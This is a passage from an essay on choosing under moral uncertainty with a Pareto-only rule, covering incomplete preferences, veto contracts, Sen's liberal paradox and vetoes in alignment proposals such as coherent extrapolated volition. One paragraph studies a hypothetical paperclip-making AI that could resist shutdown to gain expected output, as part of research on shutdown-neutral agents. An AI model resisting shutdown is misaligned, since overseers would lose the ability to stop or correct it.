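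Disagreement alone also seems too weak a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably, even without a theory of how to help someone whose preferences change. A friend who persuades Diana to get off the sofa and exercise overrides her tired self, but few people would call this disrespectful.

The defence is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting does little harm, because a better option may still turn up. But the chance of finding one depends on the number of objectives. In the earlier example with random plans, once an agent with two theories has made one improvement, the next plan has on average a 1 in 16 chance of being acceptable. With ten theories the chance is about 1 in a million, so the wait would in practice be permanent.

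## Whether the rule recommends its own replacement

An agent that refuses every disputed change may do badly on all its objectives, because gains from other changes would have offset many of the losses it avoids. Suppose an agent with two objectives receives 100 offers, one at a time. Each offer adds 3 points to one objective and takes 1 point from the other, and a fair coin decides which one gains. Every offer lowers one objective, so an agent that applies the Pareto-only rule to each offer separately refuses them all and finishes with 0 on both.

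An agent that accepted every offer would gain an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point per offer on each objective, so each objective's expected total would be 100. The standard deviation is 2 points for one offer and 2 × √100 = 20 points for all of them. An objective would finish below 0 only if it won fewer than 25 of the 100 tosses, and the chance that either objective would do so is less than 1 in 5 million.

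The agent can also apply the rule to its policies. Before the first toss, refusing all disputed offers has an expected score of 0 on both objectives, and accepting every offer has an expected score of 100 on both. Switching to accepting every offer is a Pareto improvement in expectation, so the rule allows the agent to stop applying it to single offers. The rule doesn't recommend the switch, because it never requires a change. ParetoUD would require the switch, because it rules out any policy that another acceptable policy improves on.

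Buchanan made a similar argument about constitutions. According to Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023), his ideal was unanimous agreement on constitutional rules, but he thought people choosing those rules would all agree to let some later decisions pass without unanimity. Someone has reason to agree to this if she expects to be on the winning side about as often as the losing side, and to gain more than she loses.

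The every-outcome version of the Pareto-only rule does not permit this, because the first offer the agent accepted would leave one objective at −1, and that objective would never recover if every later toss went against it. The argument therefore depends on judging policies by their expected scores. Those scores would be the same if a single toss settled all 100 offers, leaving one objective at 300 and the other at −100. The policy would still pass, even though gains and losses would no longer even out across the offers.

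Accepting everything isn't the only policy that improves on refusing everything:

| Policy | Expected score on the first objective | Expected score on the second objective | Pareto improvement on refusing everything? | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | – | No |
| Accept half the offers at random | 50 | 50 | Yes | No |
| Accept everything | 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
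| Accept offers that favour the first objective and a third of the others | 133 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Accept only offers that favour the first objective | 150 | −50 | No | Yes |

### Two vetoes and a pizza

In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell use this kind of argument against Wentworth's earlier model of an agent as a committee whose members can veto trades. Their committee consists of two friends, named after themselves, who share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

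| Friend | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The friends receive three offers to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both would like to go from mushroom to pepperoni, which the two swaps together would achieve.

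So they sign a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto on the first kind of swap, and David gives up his on the second. Together they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But if anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps are much more common than mushroom-to-anchovy swaps, David gives up more than he gets. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. Each friend gives up his veto only with a certain probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that their chance of ending up with anchovy is the same as without the contract. The contract then only moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

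Suppose that they start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If John gives up his veto for certain, David must give up his with probability 7/9. Their chances of ending up with each topping are then:

| Final topping | With both vetoes | With the randomized contract |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
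| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Each friend's expected utility rises from 3.024 to 3.072. The gain is small, but both friends would welcome the contract however large the gaps between their utilities were, as long as they ranked the toppings in the same order. The contract could therefore work even for objectives that only rank the options.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do the foundation's plan A, its current plan and plan B. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a randomized contract can always improve on strongly incomplete preferences. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, the options fall into groups, with no preferences within a group and a consistent order between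 groups. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function.

They conclude that veto-holders have an incentive to keep contracting until they act as a single utility maximizer, because only then do they have nothing left to gain from another contract. They offer this as an intuitive argument and hope that someone else will make it rigorous. The argument also doesn't determine which utility function the veto-holders will settle on, which is a bargaining problem.

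### What the contract depends on

If John and David's beliefs about which offers are coming differ too much, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both. This can be a serious obstacle when the objectives belong to different people, although Wentworth and Lorell note that people with different beliefs can also make bets or insure one another. An agent that is uncertain between moral theories doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same factual beliefs to score all of them.

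The offers also have to favour each objective reasonably often. If 90 of the 100 offers favoured the first objective, accepting everything would give it 260 points and the second objective −60. The agent could instead accept all ten offers that favoured the second objective and only a fifth of the others, which would give the first objective 44 points and the second 12. But if all 100 offers favoured the first objective, accepting any of them would leave the second worse off. The same is true of a single offer once the agent knows which objective it favours.

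Committing to accept every offer is a more difficult requirement. After each toss, the losing objective would do better if the agent refused that one offer and accepted the rest. Suppose the agent compares accepting each offer with doing nothing, and knows it will make the same comparison at every later offer. It will refuse the last offer, because one objective would lose a point and no later offer could make up for it. Knowing this, it will refuse the 99th for the same reason, and so on back to the first. It finishes with 0 on both objectives, even though it could see at the start that accepting every offer would be better for both.

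A single agent can avoid this if it uses its current plan as the baseline. Once it has adopted the policy of accepting every offer, refusing the 37th would lose 3 points on the objective that the toss has just favoured. The rule forbids that refusal because it is a loss relative to the current plan. The bias towards the status quo that made the agent refuse every offer now helps it keep to the better policy.

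Philosophers call choosing a plan and sticking to it *resolute choice*. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets it as cooperation between a decision maker's successive selves, and proposes ways to carry it out that avoid dominated strategies without too much computation. Cooperation between two people is less secure, because John could refuse the anchovy pizza when it arrived.

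In the pizza example, the friends plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If many vegetarians nearby wanted to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should be eager to get a mushroom pizza, but they ignore this when they veto trades. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd. They suggest that it makes sense if a designer or evolution shapes the preferences in advance and the agent then follows them without looking ahead. Otherwise, the friends should value each pizza partly for what they could later trade it for. That value would change as offers ran out or the friends learned more, so the contract would have to commit them to a policy rather than a fixed ranking of toppings.

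### Keeping the gaps and avoiding the losses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the short-sighted veto is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he proposes never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. A foundation that followed this policy could swap plan A for D, but could not then swap D for a spoiled version of A.

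Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. He also shows that the policy never forces the agent to choose against its preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can work out what it would do at each later stage.

Under his fuller rule, the agent also looks ahead. It rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and then picks freely among those that remain. If the foundation knew that swapping A for D would bring an offer of an improved A, it would not keep A, but it could stop at D or go on to the improved A. Thornley (2025) calls the version for a single choice Maximality. The agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the rest.

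This creates a dilemma for the pizza argument. An agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated sequences without completing its preferences, while a short-sighted agent doesn't notice what it has missed and so has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still applies to a far-sighted designer who builds a short-sighted agent, and would also apply to a foundation whose trustees write rules for staff who see only one grant application at a time.

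Sami Petersen reaches a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), using a rule adapted from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule discards every option that the agent likes less than some other option, and then every option that it likes exactly as much as a discarded one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. From the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks any that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that the agent will never accept what is, by its own standards, a sure loss, or pass up what is by those standards a sure gain. The result also holds when the agent is uncertain about the future, as long as it reasons backwards from the possible endings.

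The agent might still be gradually forced to complete its preferences, as each choice restricts the next. Petersen argues that this won't happen if the agent has considered all the possibilities in advance, and that it can only go so far even if the agent meets options it didn't foresee. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options only when they belong to the same class, it will always be free to choose arbitrarily between the best options of the different classes.

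In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth replied that such an agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that choosing one plan doesn't reveal a complete ranking, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. Both seem to be right about the agent with 100 offers. Once it has decided to accept everything, it acts like a maximizer who gives the first objective a weight between 1/4 and 3/4. But this doesn't determine how it would respond to an unexpected offer that added 2 points to the first objective and took 1 from the second, because a maximizer would accept that offer if the weight were above 1/3 and refuse it if the weight were below 1/3.

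An agent with incomplete preferences also may not have to want the randomized contract. In the pizza example, the contract never gives the friends pepperoni on a run of offers where the vetoes would have left them with mushroom. If the offers are mushroom, anchovy and cheese, for instance, they end up with mushroom under the vetoes and anchovy under the contract, and they can't agree on which is better. In every run, the two results are either the same or unranked, so the contract improves only the friends' overall chances.

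Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires an agent to prefer the better overall chances in such cases. The opposing view is that if a gamble is certain not to give an agent a result it disprefers, the agent need not disprefer the gamble. This dispute does not affect John and David, because each has complete preferences of his own and prefers the contract. It also does not affect two moral theories that each rank all the options.

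Thornley wants the gaps to survive because he hopes to build AI agents that have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late. He imagines an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.9 chance of being shut down early, after making 1 paperclip, and a 0.1 chance of being shut down late, after making 3. If it resists, it has a 0.1 chance of being shut down early, after making 0, and a 0.9 chance of being shut down late, after making 2. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2, but allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either shutdown time. An agent that ignores the probabilities of the two times, as Thornley proposes, allows shutdown. In effect, each shutdown time is a separate objective, and allowing shutdown is a Pareto improvement on resisting. A bargain that merged these objectives into one could give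 the agent a reason to resist.

But these replies defend incomplete preferences, not the Pareto-only rule. Thornley's and Petersen's rules exclude only dominated plans, so they would let an agent accept only the offers that favoured its first objective, leaving the second with an expected −50. They would also let the foundation move from A to D. The necessity claim rules out both. To keep that claim, one can borrow the idea of looking ahead and require the whole plan to be a Pareto improvement on the baseline.

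### Packages and side payments

The agent may not need a contract if it can combine offers. If the offers stay open, it can pair each one that favours the first objective with one that favours the second and accept both together. Each pair adds 2 points to both objectives. On average there are about 46 pairs, so the expected total is about 92 on each objective, and neither total can fall below 0. Pairing therefore achieves most of the gain from accepting everything, and it satisfies even the every-outcome version of the rule.

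If offers expire immediately, the agent can instead limit its losses, for example by accepting every offer except those that would leave an objective more than 10 points below its starting score. The chance that this limit would ever apply is only about 1 in 400, so the expected totals would stay very close to 100. This policy fails the every-outcome version, but it may satisfy someone who mainly worries about a large loss.

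Side payments serve the same purpose as packages when there is something all parties value. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, Nash bargaining gives them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob instead takes all the tokens and pays Alice half the proceeds, each gets $500 million. A commenter questioned whether an equal split was fair, but any payment of more than 50 cents and less than $500 million would leave both better off than dividing the tokens equally.

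Under the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, proposed by the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that economists therefore also call it the potential Pareto improvement test, and that the hypothetical compensation is in goods or money, not utility. The test permits far more changes than the Pareto-only rule, but the losers may receive nothing. Glick and Lozada point out that complete inequality can count as efficient under Kaldor's version.

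It can also approve both a change and its reversal, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose one of the foundation's programmes scores 6 and 2 on its two theories, but would score 3 and 5 if the foundation spent the money differently. Another scores 2 and 4, but would score 7 and 3 with the money spent differently. Switching from the first to the second passes the test, because 7 and 3 is better than 6 and 2 on both theories. Switching back also passes, because 3 and 5 is better than 2 and 4. *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes the standard remedy, a double test that rejects a change if its reversal would pass too. The foundation would then keep whichever programme it had first, which brings back the problem of the baseline.

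In this example, the foundation could adopt the second programme in the form that scores 7 and 3, and the Pareto-only rule already allows that. When an agent can actually provide the compensation, the Kaldor-Hicks test adds only the option of not providing it.

### What compensation could mean between theories

A moral theory can't receive a payment, so the only way to compensate one is to do something else that scores well on it. If a grant scores a point lower on a theory in which animal welfare matters, a donation to an animal charity might make up for it. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that compensation could also take the form of more weight in the parties' joint objective. A theory that lost out on one decision would then have more influence over later ones, much as in the contracts that Lloyd describes.

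This works only if the theory allows gains in one place to offset losses in another. The absolutist theory that forbids Doug to lie doesn't permit the lie even though he will tell the truth on three later occasions. If each of the 100 offers involved wronging somebody, such a theory could reject the policy of accepting them all, however many points the policy seemed to earn on the other tosses. Adding up each objective's points therefore relies on an unstated assumption, which suits theories that aim to produce as much good as possible but not theories that limit how an agent may produce it.

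Hypothetical compensation makes even less sense between theories than between people. Among people, passing the test at least means that there are enough goods or money to leave everyone better off, but two theories may have no such common resource. If the foundation adopted plan B in full because it could have spent part of the budget on D, the result would still score −1 under the second theory. Only an exchange rate between the theories could justify accepting that loss for the 10 points under the first.

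### A rule for plans

The argument defeats the step-by-step version of the rule in any case like the 100 offers. It requires that the losses fall on different objectives at different times, that each objective lets its gains offset its losses, and that the agent can keep to a plan. Refusing every disputed step is then worse in expectation on every objective, which is hard to defend as caution. In a single decision, or in a long series that always goes against the same objective, the losing objective has no gains to offset its losses, so the version for plans forbids the same changes as the version for steps.

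The version for plans doesn't undermine itself in the same way. Once an agent has adopted a Pareto-efficient policy, no other policy is better on one objective and no worse on the rest, so the rule doesn't permit it to change again. The argument doesn't lead to MEC either. If the agent had credence 0.9 in the first objective and took the scores at face value, MEC would have it accept only the offers that favoured that objective. The expected score on the second objective would fall by 50 points, so the rule would not allow the agent to switch from refusing every offer to following MEC.

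The agent can adopt a working exchange rate between the two objectives. If it accepts every offer that raises the sum of the two scores, it treats a point on one objective as worth a point on the other. It can do this without believing that the points are equally valuable, as long as it expects both objectives to end up better off. Here any rate between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1 would achieve this, but a rate of 5 to 1 would fail because the agent would always side with the same objective. The agent can therefore test a rate by its expected results on each objective separately, without first settling how much the points are worth.

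## Which objectives should have a veto

An agent following the Pareto-only rule doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each objective, as it would under MEC, but it still has to decide whether each objective belongs on its list. If the foundation lists only its first theory, the rule allows it to adopt plan B, but adding the second theory rules that plan out.

Deciding which objectives should have a veto is hardest when the objectives belong to people, because people have preferences about one another's lives. Someone who objects to how his neighbour lives can use a veto to control it.

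### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer them white. He shows that even a very weak version of this idea conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude had to.

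Suppose each of them may decide whether to read the book. Lewd prefers reading it to leaving it unread, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude prefers leaving it unread, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and respecting that unanimous preference completes a cycle. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

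The Pareto-only rule avoids the cycle by favouring whichever outcome came first:

| Starting point | What the rule permits | Effect on personal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | No change | Prude's veto stops Lewd from reading |
| Lewd reads | Staying, or switching to Prude | If the agent switches, Prude reads a book Prude would rather leave unread |
| Prude reads | No change | Lewd's veto stops Prude from putting the book down |

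Both people control their own reading only if Lewd already has the book and the agent leaves it with Lewd. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) gives an example of a similar conflict between two people who rate an AI model's answers about a political party.

Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, argues that Sen's theorem mischaracterizes liberty. On one rival view, a right gives a person control over a choice and has nothing to do with how society ranks the results. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, agrees that control matters but thinks that results matter too, and says that attending only to control doesn't remove the conflict. If Prude and Lewd each control their own reading, Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred that Prude read it instead. They could fix this with a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to.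 The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker kind of right that allows such contracts.

A common scale for the two people's preferences wouldn't help much. Sen points out that a person's claim to decide a private matter doesn't depend on caring about it more than the neighbours do. He thinks that liberty and unanimity each have to give way sometimes, and that people's own political values should guide the trade-off.

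The economist Julian Blau showed that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) avoids such preferences by letting a person decide only between options that leave everyone else's utility the same in every possible state of the world. It proves that this principle is compatible with respecting unanimity about outcomes that are certain. But the principle gives Lewd no right to read the book, because Lewd's reading it affects Prude's utility.

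### A parliament of all humanity

Nosy preferences matter much more if a powerful AI might act on them. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky describes an ideal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The AI would do what most living humans would agree they wanted if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. One suggestion for cases where people would still disagree was to use Bostrom's moral parliament, with one delegate per person instead of one per theory.

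Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give such an AI, found a serious flaw in this plan. The delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote, so a breakdown in the talks amounts to the random dictator baseline. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If everyone else would choose Heaven for all, the draw is worth

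0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to an ordinary person. That is worse than getting nothing, so the ordinary delegates would give the 1 per cent the entire future in exchange for being left out of Hell. If Hell were only 10 times as bad, the draw would be worth 0.89, and they would give up no more than 0.11. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a later post by Cederborg, draws the general conclusion that the more harm people want to do, the more power they get. They needn't be bluffing, since the delegates simply report what each person wants. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and called it more than sufficient reason to avoid this baseline.

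Bostrom designed the parliament for one person's moral uncertainty, where the flaw is much less likely to matter than it is among billions of people, some of whom are certain to want to hurt others. Cederborg observes that a moral theory could in principle require harm to another theory, but that it would be surprising to find someone who believed in a set of theories that included one like that.

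Other ways of combining preferences also have trouble with hostile people. If delegates no longer negotiate as if a random draw will decide the outcome, a 51 per cent majority can do whatever it likes to the other 49 per cent, even if it barely cares. Equalizing the variance of everyone's scores gave some protection against fanaticism when the foundation had five plans, but it works badly when there are vastly more options. Suppose there are 10²⁰ possible successor AIs, and one person scores a single one at 1 and all the rest at 0. Her favourite is about 10 billion standard deviations above everything else. Someone who scores half the options at 1 and half at 0 has a gap of only 2 standard deviations, so she outvotes about 5 billion such people.

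### A superintelligence that needs everyone's consent

In August 2023, the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, wrote in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* that plans for using very powerful AI should come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He proposed to reach them by Nash bargaining from a random dictator baseline. Cederborg replied that this would give fanatics the same advantage as in the parliament.

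Davidad answered that the randomly chosen person could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. That person could not choose to hurt heretics, because the heretics would then be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

Cederborg accepted that this was an important difference but argued that it left nothing to choose from. He imagined two people, Gregg and Jeff, who each believe that heretics must suffer. They define heresy differently, so that everybody is a heretic to at least one of them. Gregg or Jeff would veto any change that makes somebody's life better, and anybody whose life would get worse would veto the change themselves. Two such people are enough to rule out every change in a population of billions.

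A single fanatic may be enough to block every AI if he also cares about who runs the world. Suppose he thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world ruled by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no powerful AI. He vetoes any AI that spares heretics, and the heretics veto the rest. Another participant in the discussion suggested using an AI that exists but does nothing as the baseline, so that the AI's existence would no longer count as a loss. Cederborg replied that some people wouldn't regard an idle AI as ruling anything, so for them the loss would begin with its first action.

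### Can compensation restore agreement?

Cederborg says that Gregg and Jeff must be so committed that they would not consent in exchange for any amount of influence over the future. Most hostile people would probably consent if they were offered enough. In an example from the same discussion, nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake, and the AI can make 20 more. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he gets and loses one for each cake that goes to a heretic. If he gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 points and every heretic gains a point, so the change is a Pareto improvement.

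This allows some actions again, but it rewards the fanatic for his hostility. He gets more than half of the new cake, and he would have a weaker claim to that share if he hated the heretics' gains less. The Pareto test limits his power because it doesn't let the heretics end up worse off than they started, which is still a great improvement on the parliament.

Two hostile people are much harder to satisfy. Suppose that eight ordinary people would each gain one cake, and that each of two fanatics loses *r* points for every cake that goes to anybody else, including the other fanatic. If both fanatics get *x* cakes, each is at least as well off as before when

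*x* ≥ *r*(8 + *x*).

At *r* = 0.5, each fanatic needs 8 cakes, and at *r* = 0.9 each needs 72. At *r* = 1, no amount is enough, however the cakes are divided, because each cake given to one fanatic bothers the other as much as it pleases the first. So two people who mind everyone else's gains as much as they enjoy their own are enough for the emptiness argument, even if their preferences aren't infinitely strong.

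If *r* is above 1, there may be Pareto improvements again, but some of them are appalling because they make everyone's own life worse. Taking one cake from each of two people is a Pareto improvement if each enjoys the other's loss more than he minds his own. Gibbard described two neighbours with preferences of this kind, each willing to live in a house of a colour he hates so that the other has to do the same.

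Evidence can partly settle how common such preferences are. One participant in the discussion cited a finding that more than 20 per cent of people would take a punch to make sure someone they disliked received two. Taken at face value, that implies an *r* of at least 0.5 towards a few disliked people, though people who agree with the statement might not actually take the punch. Nobody knows whether a pair like Gregg and Jeff exists, but a rule that fails if they do is a fragile basis for decisions about billions of people.

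### Ignoring small or hostile objections

One remedy is to require a minimum level of support before an objective gets a veto. For moral theories this means a minimum credence, and someone has to choose that number and decide what counts as one theory. If the minimum is 0.05, a theory with credence 0.06 has a veto. If the same theory is listed as two versions with credence 0.03 each, neither version has a veto, even if they agree about the decision at hand. Anyone who holds the theory could object that its influence depends on how the agent draws up the list.

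For people, the equivalent is to ignore a small number of objections. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) suggests that AI systems should follow society's preferences only where they are clearly established, for example by near-universal agreement. Gregg and Jeff could then no longer block a change, but everyone else could also harm a small enough minority. If 99.9 per cent agreement among 8 billion people were enough, a change could go ahead despite the objections of up to 8 million, including people whose lives it would ruin. A person who would suffer under a change has a better claim to a veto than a person who wants others to suffer, but counting objectors gives their objections equal weight.

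It seems more promising to exclude preferences because of their content. Economists do this when they call a policy a Pareto improvement without asking whether somebody wants the beneficiaries to burn in hell. But someone has to decide which preferences are hostile. Gregg would say he is upholding justice, and a victim who wants her attacker in prison also wants something bad to happen to another person.

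Removing hostile preferences might not be enough. Cederborg describes two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose, who disagree about a pile of stones that builders used first in an older temple and later in a newer one. Intef thinks that any AI able to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anybody harm, and each demand is easy to meet by itself. But if each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilt the wrong temple or neither, their vetoes rule out every AI.

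A stricter filter would admit only preferences about one's own life. It would exclude Gregg, Intef and Ahmose, but also parents' concern for their children and anyone's concern for strangers. The filter would be absurd for moral theories, since utilitarianism, for example, is mostly about other people.

A milder version would let people veto changes that harm their interests, but not changes they merely dislike. Prude could then object to being made to read the book but not to Lewd's enjoying it. This is close to John Stuart Mill's view of liberty. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) restates Mill's suggestion as the thesis that a change can pass a liberal test without unanimous support. It finds that the liberal test and the unanimity test agree more often than one might expect if people's preferences are suitably related to everyone's interests. When the tests disagree,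 someone has to decide what a person's interests are, and Prude may sincerely believe that the book would corrupt Lewd and harm the whole town.

### Asking what people would want on reflection

Perhaps Gregg is mistaken. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. If most hostility rests on mistakes like this, giving vetoes only to idealized preferences would remove that hostility without anyone having to condemn it.

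Cederborg doubts that idealization would remove all of it. Gregg's demand is a value and needn't depend on any false belief, so learning more facts might leave it intact. Even if reflection softened nearly everybody, two exceptions would be enough. Designers could choose a method guaranteed to make Gregg harmless, but then they would be rewriting his values and calling the result his. Gregg could object to that, and so could anyone who worried about what else the method would rewrite.

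Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act where most people's idealized wishes agree, rather than giving everyone a veto. It would avoid turning everybody into paperclips, for example, but would leave matters like pizza toppings alone. If the idealized wishes agreed on nothing, he would suspect that the designers had chosen a silly way to idealize people and should think again. That is sensible, but it means the designers judge the method partly by whether they find its results plausible.

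Yudkowsky also suggests a fallback in case most people turn out to be selfish even on reflection. The AI would use the idealized wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the plan based on everyone's idealized wishes. If it rejected the plan, it would exclude anyone whose idealized self, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. It would then repeat the test, and a second rejection would shut it down. Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in this, since people who would disregard others can't complain when others disregard them. Everyone else might still ask why only the contributors get a veto. Intef and Ahmose would probably pass the filter, since they may care a great deal about other people.

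### Giving each person a say over preferences about them

Cederborg proposes giving each person some control over which preferences about them count. In one version, the AI considers a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or Steve approves of its being considered. The same rule protects everyone else. Gregg can still want heretics to suffer, but the heretics can keep the AI from considering that preference, so he can't use it to block improvements to their lives or to gain concessions. Cederborg told Davidad that adding this rule to his proposal would solve both problems. Cederborg considers such control necessary, but not sufficient, for an AI to be safe for individuals.

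This is the most attractive of the filters, because the person a preference concerns decides what to do with it. Steve can accept his friends' hopes for him and reject a stranger's wish to see him punished, and nobody has to draw up a list of forbidden motives. But someone still has to judge which preferences are "about Steve". Gregg might say that he only wants the world to have a righteous AI, much as Intef wants one that rebuilds the right temple. If Steve plays loud music at night, his neighbour's wish for quiet is partly about Steve and partly about the neighbour's own sleep. Cederborg admits that many cases will be borderline but thinks enough are clear for the test to be useful.

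The exception for concern about well-being is also open to abuse. Someone might want to punish heretics because he believes suffering will save their souls. To exclude him, the AI would need a view of what well-being is, or have to let Steve decide that too.

Existing rights could settle some of these boundaries. *Aligned with Whom?* describes rights as a common way for societies to record the preferences they agree on, while leaving people free in other matters. However, these rights may leave out the very people who need protection, and people whose way of life the law has never recognized could object to starting from them.

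Personal spheres also bring back Sen's paradox. If Prude and Lewd each exclude the other's preference about what they themselves read, the remaining preferences lead to Lewd reading the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it. They can agree to waive their objections, but if they don't, the protection blocks a change that both want. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the paradox to people who describe and understand the same events differently. The conflict persists even then, though some researchers had hoped that allowing for such differences would weaken it.

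### Parties left off the list

Every filter makes action easier by removing vetoes, but a change that all the remaining parties welcome can be terrible for someone else. Suppose a rule gives vetoes to only two people, one who hates half of a group of ten and one who wants the group's average welfare to rise. A change that takes 10 points from each of the five hated people and gives 20 to each of the other five raises the average by 5, so both veto holders approve. Cederborg uses a similar pair to argue that shrinking the list of veto holders until some Pareto improvement exists could give great power to hostile people who are just willing to make a deal.

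Any real list of whose objectives count leaves someone out. Yudkowsky would consult all living humans, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. He argues, among other reasons, that this is a simple boundary everyone involved in the decision can accept, and that including animals from the start might build in a mistake, since their idealized preferences could be very strange. If animals do matter, he expects people's idealized wishes to protect them, because a minority that cares strongly can outweigh a majority that cares little.

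That protection depends on somebody on the list caring enough to object. Yudkowsky worries about a future in which 90 per cent of people would happily own artificial people as slaves. The artificial people would not be on the list, and the remaining 10 per cent might lose the argument. Under a Pareto-only rule, a single listed person who objected could block the practice, but only if it hadn't already begun. Likewise, a vegan could veto new kinds of cruelty to animals but couldn't end factory farming, because it already exists.

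Such a veto is also a preference about somebody else's life, so a filter that admitted only preferences about one's own life would exclude the vegan along with Gregg and Jeff. Cederborg's rule would keep her objection because it expresses concern for the animals, but there would be no way to ask the animals whether they approved.

The agent also could not easily add a party it had wrongly left off the list. Adding a party changes the agent's policy, so under the Pareto-only rule, anyone already on the list who expected to lose from the change could veto it.

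## Differing beliefs and learning which objective counts

The list of objectives may also include one that the agent later finds strong reason to reject. Suppose the foundation has credence one half in each of its theories until a new argument raises its credence in the first to 0.99. With the current plan as its baseline, the Pareto-only rule still permits A, C and D and still forbids B, because it depends only on the scores. Under MEC, the decision could change twice as credence in the first theory rises. If a point on the second theory is worth five on the first, A has the highest expected choiceworthiness until that credence reaches 5/7, or about 0.71. D then has the highest until about 0.74, and B does above that.

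The rule does respond to evidence about facts. If the foundation learned that B wouldn't do the harm that the second theory condemns, B's score on that theory would rise and the rule might permit it. Evidence about which objective is right makes no difference unless it reduces credence in a theory to zero. This rarely happens, because under Bayes' theorem the agent would have to observe something that the theory ruled out completely. If the foundation wants such evidence to affect its choices, it therefore has to drop improbable theories from the list and decide how improbable a theory must be before it is dropped.

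The effects of dropping a theory can be hard to undo. Suppose the foundation drops the second theory and adopts B, and a better argument later raises its credence in that theory to 0.99. Even if it puts the theory back on the list, the foundation still has to keep B under the rule, because every other plan scores lower on the first theory.

The rule also gives an agent little reason to look for evidence. A hypothetical study of the moral arguments would point to the true theory with probability 0.99, whichever theory that is. At the exchange rate of five to one, a follower of MEC would choose A without the study, for an expected choiceworthiness of 10.5. With the study, she would choose B or A depending on the result, for an expected 14.83, so the study is worth about 4.3 points to her. If a foundation applies the Pareto-only rule after the study, the rule permits the same plans whatever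 the result. The result could help the foundation choose among A, C and D, but only if it has not already adopted one of them.

### Weights that follow predictions

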